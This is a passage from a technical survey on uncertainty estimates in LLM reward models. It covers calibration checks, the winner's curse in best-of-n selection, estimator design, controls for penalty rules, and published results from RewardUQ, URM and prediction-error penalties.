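RewardUQ compares four of the designs described earlier: 20 small heads on a frozen language model, eight low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian linear head. It builds them on general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout take a lot of compute to run, so RewardUQ tests them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

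The team trained on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) or Tulu 3 (273,000) and tested on RewardBench. To choose settings, they used about 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. They picked the settings with the highest ranking score among those that kept ECE within 0.05 and bound calibration error within 0.01.

The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered most. Starting from Skywork-Reward-V2 raised both accuracy and the rate of confident right answers, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. With plain Qwen3 as the base, those two did worse than the adapters and dropout, which adapt the language model itself. Ranking scores rose with model size, but by less and less, and the team attributes the shrinking gains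 to overconfidence in larger models.

Calibration was mostly good and differed less clearly between the methods. The *RewardUQ* project page reports ECE below 0.10 and bound calibration error below 0.04 in all configurations. The paper's appendix states only that errors were "typically" below these values, and bound calibration error spiked sharply for the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. These limits are looser than those the team applied to the validation pairs, so calibration may have worsened on the new benchmark.

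The base-model result is stronger evidence about the mean rewards than about the spreads. Skywork-Reward-V2 had already been trained on around 100 times as many pairs as the largest training set in the comparison, and the table shows that higher accuracy alone raises the ranking score at $a = 0.2$. According to the appendix, the balance between confident right and confident wrong answers improved too. Measuring how much the spreads contributed would require holding the means fixed.

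The multipliers make the methods harder to compare. Doubling $\beta$ makes more intervals overlap and so changes the ranking score, but it would make no difference in a downstream test where the evaluator tunes the penalty size for each model.

### Should uncertainty be tested in isolation?

Testing in isolation avoids the cost and confounding influences of policy training. It also let RewardUQ fill a gap left by earlier studies, most of which had picked one uncertainty method and reported downstream results without showing whether another method would have done better.

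The opposing argument starts from the team's own caveat that the ranking score may miss some of what matters in use. Any such score depends on an assumption about how much harm errors do, and that harm varies by use. In the worked example at $a = 0.2$, one more confident error lowers the score 840/360, or about 2.3, times as much as one more confident right answer raises it. The ratio is 4 at $a = 0$ and 1 at $a = 1$. Suppose that in some use a confident error does ten times as much harm as a confident right answer does good. The model in the worked example is then worth 500 − 400 = 100 and the more confident model is worth 660 − 800 = −140, which reverses their order under the ranking score.

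Only a downstream test can show whether calibrated uncertainty estimates improve decisions. Thies and colleagues leave the downstream effect of miscalibration to future work.

### Calibration of the responses that get picked

Benchmark pairs are a fixed set of responses, whereas best-of-n picks the response with the highest score, which is often one that the reward model overrates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect when developers choose among noisily measured changes to a model, and it carries over to responses. If true qualities and errors are independent and follow bell curves, the score of the best of $K$ candidates overstates its true quality by

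$$(1 - h^2)\, s\, \kappa_K$$

on average, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects true quality, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.77 for 16). If true quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, then $s = 1.41$, $h^2 = 0.5$, and the pick from 16 responses scores about 1.25 too high. Over all 16 responses the errors average zero, so a check on randomly drawn responses would find no bias. For the same reason, intervals with the right coverage on random responses can lose it on the selected ones.

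This bias disappears if scores are calibrated at every level, so that responses to a prompt that score 2.5 have an average quality of 2.5. In the example they average 1.25 (taking the overall mean as zero), and halving every score would correct this. But one has to verify the correction at the top of the range, where a benchmark has few responses.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show how much depends on that region. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of responses at quantile $u$ of the scores for a prompt, the average quality of the best-of-n pick is

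$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

In best-of-64 selection, 47% of picks come from the top 1% of scores. Suppose a reward model accurately predicts the chance that a response is correct, except in that top 1%, where its predictions are 0.5 too high. Its ECE over all responses is only 0.005, but it overstates the chance that its best-of-64 pick is correct by 0.24 on average.

An average can miss a failure at the top of the score range. Gui and colleagues checked the top of the range for 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. Comparing the top four with the average also predicted where limiting n would help on held-out prompts. It ranked a case where the limit helped above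 one where it didn't 98% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Thies and colleagues prove that calibrated pairwise probabilities can also give the wrong probability that a response is the best of several. In an example adapted from theirs, a reward model gives three responses equal scores. A third of raters rank the responses 1-2-3, a third rank them 3-2-1, and the rest split evenly among the other four orders. Raters then split evenly on every pair, as the model predicts. The equal scores also imply that each response is the favourite of a third of raters, but only a sixth favour response 2.

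Calibration also depends on where the responses come from. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly written solution will end in a correct answer. Compared with the success rate of repeated attempts to finish the solutions, these estimates were consistently too high, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measured the disagreement between two reward models trained on a gold model's labels. On ordinary responses, disagreement had a correlation of −0.05 with the gold score, but very high disagreement, which was common in responses written to exploit the reward model, indicated poor quality. The −0.05 alone doesn't show that disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty, because a useful measure should track the reward model's errors, which can also occur on good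 responses. An evaluator should therefore repeat the calibration check on responses from the policy that the reward model will judge.

### Checking a distribution with pairwise labels

Most preference data record only which of two responses won, while many reward models output a separate reward distribution for each response. The evaluator can compute the probability that a draw from one distribution exceeds a draw from the other, then score it with log loss or the Brier score. This calculation assumes the two rewards are independent, which is wrong if a strict rater marks both responses down.

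To isolate what the spreads contribute, the evaluator can replace them all with one constant fitted on validation pairs and recompute log loss on the test pairs. If the loss doesn't rise, the individual spreads did not improve the predictions by this measure.

Pairwise labels leave the width of each distribution largely undetermined. In the formula for the mean-and-variance head, doubling every mean and spread leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. RewardUQ's appendix shows that under the Bradley-Terry model, random variation in the rewards only flattens the curve relating score gap to preference probability. A gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives a probability of about 0.65, and so does a gap of 0.6 with no variation.

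Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they trained a version of their diffusion model on preferences alone. They had no absolute ratings to learn from, so they made up target rewards centred on zero, with a gap of 1 between the preferred and the rejected response. The scale of that version's spreads comes partly from this choice.

*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) derives a coverage guarantee for score gaps from preference labels, provided that the assumed preference model is correct. It forms a set of outcomes that should contain the rater's choice with a stated probability, then keeps the score gaps that make an outcome in that set likely enough. With only two responses, the resulting range of gaps can be very wide. It includes every gap if the set contains both outcomes, and it has a lower limit but no upper limit if the set contains only "A wins".

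One label per pair also isn't enough to tell whether raters disagree. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for 100 pairs and the labels favour the first response in 70. This could be because 70% of raters would prefer the first response in every pair, or because all raters would prefer it in 70 pairs and none would in the other 30. ECE, the Brier score and log loss are the same in both cases, but a better model could predict each label only in the second.

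Each pair therefore needs repeated ratings when a model's spread is meant to represent disagreement, as it is for mean-and-variance, quantile and diffusion models. Two ratings per pair are enough to distinguish the two cases in the example, since two raters would disagree on about 42% of pairs in the first and on none in the second. Checking the bounds for an individual pair takes far more ratings. If the true preference rate is 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is 0.14 with ten raters and 0.05 with a hundred.

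With repeated ratings, a model can match the amount of disagreement and still get the majority wrong. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts 0.8 of annotators will choose a label when the true share is 0.2. The variance is 0.16 in both cases. The paper therefore measures both whether predicted variance rises with human variance and how close the predicted distribution is to the human one.

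*Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested how well reward models identify pairs of responses on which raters disagree. For ordinary single-score models, it treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement. A reported spread should identify disagreement better than this gap does, since the gap can be computed from any single-score model without extra training.

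## Designing a best-of-n test

A best-of-n test needs many new responses to each prompt, generated by the language model that developers plan to use. The evaluator applies every decision rule to the same stored responses, so the true quality of the selected responses differs between two rules only because the rules pick different responses.

### The procedure

The evaluator first fixes the prompts and the policy, including the sampling temperature and any standing instructions. The prompts should be a random sample of the intended use, with some set aside for tuning penalties. In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead chose 100 prompts with an algorithm that favours variety. This covers more kinds of request with the same number of prompts, but the average result on such prompts doesn't estimate the average on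 users' actual requests.

The policy then generates M responses to each prompt, independently and with the same settings. Pooling responses from several policies changes what the test measures. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) points out that four responses from each of two policies are not equivalent to eight from one.

Next, the reward model scores every response. The evaluator should store all of the model's outputs, such as each ensemble member's scores, so that new rules can be tested later without another run. The evaluator also measures the true quality of every response in a way chosen in advance. Grading with a language model can be cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $199 to have GPT-4 rate 25,600 responses, with ten sampled ratings for each.

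Finally, each rule turns every response's reward distribution into one number, and the evaluator ranks the M responses to each prompt by that number. The evaluator then uses the rankings to estimate the average true quality of the selected response for n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and plots it against n.

### Reusing all M responses

Suppose the evaluator has 256 responses to a prompt and wants to know how good best-of-16 is. Averaging over every possible set of 16 is better than using only the first 16, which would make the result depend heavily on which responses happened to come first. There are about $10^{25}$ such sets, but a short formula gives the average over all of them.

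Rank the responses from the lowest score to the highest. The i-th response wins in a set of size n only if the set contains it and the other n − 1 responses all rank below it. Its share of wins is therefore

$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{M}{n},$$

and the estimated quality of best-of-n for this prompt is $\sum_i w_i q_i$, where $q_i$ is the true quality of the i-th response. The test averages this over prompts. Gao and colleagues used this estimator for their overoptimization curves, and Chen and colleagues call it standard practice.

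For example, a prompt might have four responses with true qualities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, listed from the lowest score to the highest. They form six pairs, and the higher-scoring response wins each pair, so the four responses win zero, one, two and three times respectively. The estimate for n = 2 is therefore (0.6 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4)/6 = 0.60.

| n | Quality of the pick | Best quality available | Regret |
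|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.717 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.825 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

(The third column uses the same formula with the responses ranked by true quality.)

Some practical details affect the estimate:

- At n = M there is only one possible set, so each prompt contributes a single pick and the right-hand end of the curve is noisy. The top-ranked response has a weight of n/M, which is 0.25 for n = 64 and M = 256. An M of at least four times the largest n seems a sensible minimum.
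- Sets should not contain the same response twice. Four random draws with replacement from four responses include only 2.7 different ones on average. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares ways to estimate an expected maximum and shows that drawing with replacement gives estimates that are too low on average. For true quality the error can go either way, because quality may fall as n grows.
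- When responses tie, Shah and Li average their weights. Otherwise the sorting routine would favour whichever response comes first in the file.
- The binomial coefficients can overflow for large pools. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this by cancelling common factors. One can also start from $w_M = n/M$ and work down with $w_{i-1} = w_i\,(i-n)/(i-1)$.
- A rule whose penalty depends on the number of candidates needs a new ranking for each n. A rule that rescales the scores within each set has no fixed ranking, so the evaluator has to simulate random sets.

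### Peak, final value, drop and regret

Four numbers describe the curve. The peak is its highest value, 0.60 at n = 2 in the example. The final value is the quality at the largest n tested, here 0.40. The drop is the peak minus the final value, here 0.20. The fourth, regret, has a separate value for each n.

In the example, regret rises from n = 1 to n = 2 even though the pick gets better, because the best available response improves faster. Regret is therefore useful for comparing rules at the same n but not for choosing n. A small drop in quality as n grows isn't enough to recommend a rule, because picking at random has a quality of 0.525 for every n and so shows no drop at all.

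Measurement noise inflates regret, but Shah and Li's method can reduce this if the evaluator has several measurements of each response. The evaluator picks the best response using all but one of the K measurements, estimates its quality from the remaining one, repeats this with each measurement held out in turn, and averages the estimates. Shah and Li prove that if the measurements are independent, this average is an unbiased estimate of the quality of the response that K − 1 measurements would pick. Repeated calls to the same judge may not be independent. In one of their simulations, with true values between 0 and 1 and noise of 0.4, a correlation of 0.4 between measurements of the same response made the estimate 0.14 too high.

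Averages over prompts can also mislead if the quality measure has a wider scale on some prompts than on others, as can happen with a gold reward model. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) converts each response's reward into the probability that the response beats a fresh one to the same prompt. Converting true quality in the same way puts every prompt on the same scale, but it hides how much better the pick is than the alternatives.

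### A metric that averages over the top responses

Chen and colleagues argue that best-of-n curves are unstable because they depend on a single response from each set. When they switched from the highest-scoring response to the second highest, an ensemble of three reward models fell from second to sixth out of ten on one standard ranking measure, and a model with five output heads rose from seventh to second.

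Their alternative is called RETA, short for "reliability at η". It averages true quality over the fraction η of responses that score highest, then divides by the average quality of all responses to the prompt:

$$\mathrm{RETA}(\eta) = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{\mathbb{E}[q \mid \text{score in the top } \eta]}{\mathbb{E}[q]}.$$

A value of 1 means the selection is no better than random. If the responses to a prompt average 6 on a ten-point scale and the top quarter averages 6.6, that prompt contributes 1.1.

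To estimate it, Chen and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat write 256 responses to each of their 100 prompts. They then repeatedly drew samples of roughly 121 to 202 of these responses and averaged the results. Larger samples give a more accurate top fraction, but they differ less, so averaging over them removes less noise. For the top quarter, the ten reward models scored between 1.032 and 1.063. Ranking by GPT-4's ratings, which served as true quality, gave 1.184, so even the best reward model achieved only about a third of the possible gain over 1. The model with the highest pairwise accuracy on the source dataset's test split (83%) came ninth.

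RETA works with any ranking, so an evaluator can compute it for lower-bound scores as well as for mean rewards. But at η = 1/4, which covers the top quarter of responses, it tests only mild selection. Responses in that quarter average the 87.5th percentile of scores, the same as a best-of-7 pick, while a best-of-64 pick averages above the 98th. RETA at this setting can therefore miss overoptimization that appears only at large n. Three of the ten reward models got worse as η approached zero. A smaller η would detect this decline, but Chen and colleagues note that it also makes the metric noisier.

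Dividing by the average also works poorly on some scales. If only 2% of the responses to a mathematics problem are correct, that problem can contribute a value as high as 50, and if none are correct, the ratio is undefined. The ratio is also meaningless for gold rewards centred on zero. RETA is a useful supplement for ratings on a positive scale, but it doesn't replace the best-of-n curve, which measures the quality of the response a user would receive.

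### Why the winner's score is too high

An evaluator needs to measure the winner's true quality because the winner's score tends to overstate it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why the selected option's estimate is too high on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the selected option's value by 0.85 on average.

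Real differences between options reduce the effect but don't remove it. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader found an error in their simulation.

For best-of-n, let each score be $s = q + e$, where true quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent standard normal variables. Quality and error have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of a high score:

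$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The best of 16 responses has an average score of 2.50 and an average true quality of 1.25, which gives the overstatement of 1.25 calculated earlier. A reward model like this is not especially bad. It ranks 75% of random pairs correctly under the same normal-noise model, which Wen and colleagues use to relate accuracy to overoptimization.

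For the same reason, an interval centred on the winner's raw score misses the true quality too often. For a randomly chosen response, the score plus or minus 1.645 contains the true quality 90% of the time, but the winner's error averages 1.25, which is most of that margin.

| n | Average score of the winner | Average true quality | Coverage of the raw 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
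| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | about 85% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | about 70% |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | about 50% |

Coverage is worse when the candidates hardly differ in quality. If all 16 responses are equally good, the interval contains the winner's true quality only when none of the 16 errors exceeds 1.645, which happens with probability $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. In simulations from *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), ordinary 90% intervals for a winner had coverage of 0.9% with no differences between candidates, 78% with medium differences and 89% with large ones.

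One possible fix is to widen every interval to account for the number of candidates. Neufeld and colleagues tested this with one candidate four standard deviations better than the rest. The widened intervals covered the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won.

Moving the interval works better if the evaluator knows how much of the variance in scores reflects quality, which can be estimated from prompts with known true quality. In the example, the interval $s/2 \pm 1.16$ has 90% coverage for the winner at every n and is narrower than the original. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows how conformal methods can instead restore coverage for selected cases by calibrating only on cases that remain comparable with the new one after selection. For best-of-16, an evaluator could set the interval's width from the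 errors on the best-of-16 picks for a separate set of prompts.

A winner can be worse than predicted even without independent noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which outcomes contain no noise, the fitted model is accurate and calibrated, and the analyst splits the data into separate samples. The model still recommends a worthless option whose predicted value is close to the best achievable, because the search for the best option leads to a region where the model is much less accurate. A reward model can fail in the same way on unusual responses, so the evaluator has to measure the winners' true quality.

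Correcting the winner's score doesn't necessarily improve the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that regret depends only on which option the decision maker selects, not on its estimated value. For example, halving every score leaves the same response in first place.

### When noise makes quality fall

With equal, independent normal noise, selecting from more candidates never lowers expected true quality. If quality has standard deviation $\sigma_q$ and every error has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the expected quality of the pick is

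$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}\;\kappa_n,$$

where $\kappa_n$ is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. Since $\kappa_n$ rises with n, so does expected quality, however large the noise. Gao and colleagues make this point about their own curves, which did fall. They conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or something other than independent noise was at work.

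If the reward model is equally uncertain about every response to a prompt, a penalty for uncertainty can't help, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. It can help only if the size of the errors differs between responses to the same prompt.

Suppose true quality is again standard normal. One response scores 3 with an error spread of 0.5, and another scores 6 with an error spread of 3. Expected true quality is the score divided by $1+\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the error spread:

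| Response | Score | Error spread | Expected true quality | Score minus one spread | Score minus two spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 0.5 | 3/1.25 = 2.4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Unusual | 6 | 3 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 3 | 0 |

The unusual response has the higher score but is better only about 4% of the time. Subtracting one spread from each score still selects it, 3 to 2.5. Subtracting two spreads selects the familiar response, 2 to 0, as does any multiple above 1.2. An evaluator who tested only a multiple of one would wrongly conclude that this reward model's uncertainty is useless.

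Subtracting the penalty has a similar effect to dividing by $1+\sigma^2$, but only for scores above the average. If both responses scored −1, their expected qualities would be −0.8 for the familiar one and −0.1 for the unusual one. The unusual response would be the better choice, but a lower-bound score would select the familiar one. This matters little at large n, where the leading candidates nearly always score well above average, but it can matter at n = 2. If the reward model had already divided by $1+\sigma^2$, it would report means of 2.4 and 0.6, and its user would need no penalty.

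Unequal spreads can also produce the rise and fall that equal noise can't. Suppose 90% of the responses to a prompt have an error spread of 0.5 and the other 10% have a spread of 3. Expected true quality is then approximately:

| n | Highest score | Highest expected quality, given score and spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 256 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

At n = 256, about 98% of the responses picked by highest score come from the most uncertain tenth, where a high score is mostly error. A rule that uses the spreads avoids those responses and keeps improving as n grows. This is the best case for an uncertainty-aware reward model, since the spreads here are exactly right. The test has to measure how accurate a real model's spreads are.

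### Controls

If a cautious rule beats an ordinary reward model, the uncertainty estimates may not be the reason. Each control below removes one other explanation.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same model's mean rewards, without the spreads | The distributional model simply has better means |
| Spreads shuffled between responses to the same prompt | Any penalty of this size would help, whichever responses it falls on |
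| The response with the lowest spread, ignoring the mean | The spread works as a quality score in its own right |
| A penalty on length | The spread mostly measures how long a response is |
| An ordinary ensemble that uses the same compute | The extra computation would help as much without a spread |
| Penalty strength tuned on separate prompts | The gain comes from fitting the penalty to the test |

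Shuffling matters because even a meaningless penalty can raise true quality. Such a penalty makes the choice depend less on the score, which has much the same effect as reducing n. In the last example, reducing n from 256 to 16 would raise the true quality of the highest-scoring response from 0.7 to 1.2 without any information about uncertainty. The real spreads should therefore lead to better choices than both the shuffled spreads and the mean reward at its own best n, which the evaluator picks on the tuning prompts. If higher-scoring responses tend to have wider spreads, the evaluator should shuffle only among responses with similar scores to preserve this relationship.

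*From Curiosity to Caution* shows why the uncertainty signal needs its own test. Its signal comes from a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and a large prediction error marks a response as unusual. On two of the paper's three datasets, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward worked better than combining the signal with the reward. The signal therefore helped select good responses on those datasets, beyond indicating when to distrust the reward. The paper also tested whether the reward model's own features matter by training the small network to predict a random network's features instead.

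A length penalty is a simple baseline to compare with the uncertainty penalty, because reward models often overrate long answers. The evaluator subtracts a multiple of the word count from the mean reward and tunes that multiple as carefully as the uncertainty penalty. If the two penalties do equally well, the spread may provide no useful information beyond word count. The evaluator can then remove the part of the spread that length predicts and check whether the remainder still improves the choice of answers.

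For an ensemble, the equal-compute control is the plain average of its members. For dropout with 20 runs, it might be an ensemble that needs about as much compute as the 20 runs. A developer could also use the extra compute to generate more responses. Suppose writing a response takes 10 units of compute and scoring it once takes 1. Sixteen responses with five scoring runs each take 16 × 15 = 240 units, which is enough for 21 responses with one run each. The developer should then compare best-of-16 using a five-member ensemble with best-of-21 using a single model.

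Tuning on the test prompts brings back the optimizer's curse, because the penalty strength that scores best does so partly by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* measured a stronger version of this in systems that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whatever scored best. When a system used 16 items for selection, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Tuning a single penalty is a much smaller search, so the bias should be smaller too. Every rule should get the same number of settings, including a penalty of zero. If tuning selects zero, the test found no benefit from using the spread on these prompts.

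### Intervals for the results

The unit of analysis is the prompt. A test with 500 prompts and 256 responses each has 128,000 responses but only 500 independent cases, because responses to the same prompt share its difficulty. Shah and Li warn against treating responses or repeated scores from one pool as independent replicates. When several pools share a prompt, Shah and Li first average the results within that prompt.

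To compare two rules at a given n, the evaluator computes the difference in quality between their picks for each prompt and averages the differences. If the differences over 500 prompts average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.022, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.094. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would lose much of this precision. If each rule's quality varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be 0.063, and the 95% interval would include zero.

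Resampling gives intervals for quantities without a simple formula, such as the drop:

1. Store the whole curve for every prompt and every rule.
2. Draw 500 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all of a prompt's results together.
3. Average the curves over these prompts and compute the quantities of interest, including the differences between rules.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

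The measured peak is the maximum of several noisy averages, so it is too high on average. Even if the true curve is flat, the measured curve will usually show a drop from its peak to the largest n. Resampling estimates the noise but doesn't remove this bias. The evaluator can avoid it by choosing the peak's n on the tuning prompts and then measuring the change from that n to the largest n on the test prompts.

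A bootstrap interval reflects only the sources of variation that are resampled. *From Curiosity to Caution* computes its intervals from three bootstrapped sets of responses, so they reflect variation in the policy's responses but not in the benchmark's prompts. Resampling prompts still treats the reward model as fixed, which is enough for a developer deciding whether to use one particular model. A claim that one uncertainty method beats another also requires training each method several times with different random seeds, because two training runs of the same method may differ by more than the two methods do.

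## What best-of-n tests have found

In most published best-of-n tests, plain selection fails at large n and a cautious rule limits the damage. The reason the cautious rule helps is less clear, because most tests include only one or two of the controls that would rule out other explanations.

### Ensembles, Bayesian adapters and URM

The earliest of these tests used ensembles. The cautious rules of Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking (selecting responses that exploit a reward model's mistakes) but don't eliminate it, because the members share errors. Later researchers looked for ensembles that need less compute, and *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* describes two such studies. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles of small adapters helped best-of-n about as much as ensembles of full models,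 while ensembles that differed only in the last layer helped little. Zhai and colleagues (2024) objected that adapters trained in the ordinary way turn out too similar, and added a term to the training loss to make them differ.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* tests a reward model whose uncertainty comes from a Laplace approximation over its adapter weights. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 70-million-parameter reward model scored them. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training pairs and measured true quality. True quality fell at large n when responses were chosen by mean reward alone. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the mean helped considerably, and the variance penalty did perhaps slightly better, especially at smaller n.

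This comparison isolates the effect of the spread better than most, because the researchers compute the approximation after ordinary training, which leaves the mean reward unchanged. The setup also favors cautious rules, since the reward model is a hundred times smaller than the gold model and probably makes many errors that a penalty could reduce. Ensembles without any penalty also clearly beat the single reward model, so a developer with the resources for several reward models has another way to reduce the problem.

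In their best-of-n test, Lou and colleagues used their mean-and-variance reward model, URM, and an ensemble of three such models, URME, to choose among responses that Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote to the general instructions in AlpacaEval. A GPT-4 judge compared each pick with a reference answer from an older model, and the win rate rose with n. They describe no penalty for uncertainty in this test, so the result reflects only the mean rewards and doesn't test the spread.

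Lou and colleagues' accuracy test is more relevant. Using 2,000 held-out prompts, they discarded every response pair if either response's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, and measured pairwise accuracy on the rest. For URM, the uncertainty was the variance summed over attributes such as helpfulness. For URME, it was the largest gap between two ensemble members' scores. Both were more accurate on the pairs with low uncertainty.

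So these spreads give some information about where the reward model makes mistakes. However, pairs with a large difference in mean score are easier to rank, and the comparison doesn't include filtering by that difference, which is possible with any reward model. The result also doesn't apply directly to best-of-n, because the spread filter may mostly pick out hard prompts.

Lou and colleagues also found much wider spreads on unfamiliar inputs, but this is weak evidence for best-of-n, where the spread has to distinguish between new responses to the same ordinary prompt. The unfamiliar inputs were multiplication problems such as 233 × 6124, with correct answers, and the familiar ones came from the reward model's own training data.

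### Prediction error as uncertainty

*From Curiosity to Caution* reports the most detailed test, which uses a single ordinary reward model and goes up to n = 512. In reinforcement learning, researchers sometimes encourage an agent to explore unfamiliar situations by training a small network to predict features of what the agent encounters and giving the agent a "curiosity" bonus where the prediction is poor. The paper uses the same prediction error as its measure of uncertainty, but applies it as a penalty in best-of-n.

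The method has three steps:

1. Take the internal features $T(x,y)$ that the first ten layers of the frozen reward model compute for a prompt and response.
2. Train a smaller network $P_\theta$ to predict these features on typical responses. Here, the policy wrote them to questions from the training part of GSM8K, and the predictor needed no labels.
3. For a new response, use the squared prediction error as the uncertainty:

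$$u(x,y) = \lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

A large error marks an unusual response. The method needs no ensemble, and computing the uncertainty costs about as much as computing the reward.

The researchers standardize the reward and the uncertainty so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a separate set of responses. They write the penalized score as the reward minus $\lambda u$. But their settings run from 0 for the reward alone to 1 for the uncertainty alone, which implies a blend,

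$$(1-w)\,z_r - w\,z_u,$$

where $z_r$ and $z_u$ are the standardized reward and uncertainty. At $w = 0.8$, a response that is one standard deviation more unusual needs a reward four standard deviations higher to make up for it.

Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote the responses, and an open reward model called OASST scored them. A response counted as good only if its final answer was correct. The three datasets were GSM8K, MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K questions. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

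| Dataset | Highest reward | Reward with penalty | Lowest prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly eliminated the drop in accuracy at large n. At n = 512 it raised accuracy by 9.6 points, to 1.8 points above the best the reward alone achieved at any n. The paper's "15.5% boost" overstates the gain because it compares the peak accuracy with the penalty (82.6%) to the accuracy without it at n = 512 (71.5%). With both measured at n = 512, the relative gain is 13.4%.

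On the other two datasets, the penalty reduced the damage but didn't make large n worthwhile. At n = 512, the penalized rule scored 10.1% on MATH-500 and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard, while plain selection had reached 11.5% and 17.3% at smaller n. A developer who used a few labelled questions to find a good n would have done better with the plain reward. (Measured peaks are slightly too high, but this is unlikely to account for a gap of 6 points.)

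### How the penalty strength was chosen

The researchers tried six weights on GSM8K and also replaced the reward model's features with those of a network with random weights.

| Weight on uncertainty | Peak, reward model's features | n = 512, reward model's features | n = 512, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward alone) | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
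| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 (uncertainty alone) | 81.3% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The appendix gives the weight used for the main results as 0.2 in its text and 0.8 in its list of settings. The main GSM8K results (82.6% and 81.1%) match those for 0.8 and are far from those for 0.2. The paper mentions no separate questions for tuning, so the researchers appear to have chosen the weight on the same questions they used for the reported results, which would bias those results upward through the optimizer's curse. The bias is probably small on GSM8K, where every weight from 0.6 upwards gives about 80% or 81% at n = 512.

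The best weight differs between datasets, which is a bigger problem for a developer. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward beat the blend. Someone who tuned the weight on GSM8K and applied it to BigBench-Hard would have lost half the accuracy available at n = 512.

The researchers also compared six predictor designs and five depths. Predictors that matched the reward model's features more closely made selection slightly worse. The two largest networks had about half the prediction error of the small ones on their training objective, but their accuracy at n = 512 was 80.2% and 78.4%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the small ones. The paper's explanation is that a very good predictor also predicts the features of unusual responses, so its errors no longer distinguish them from ordinary ones. Prediction error therefore depends partly on how limited the predictor is, and it can't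 be used to estimate how far off the reward might be.

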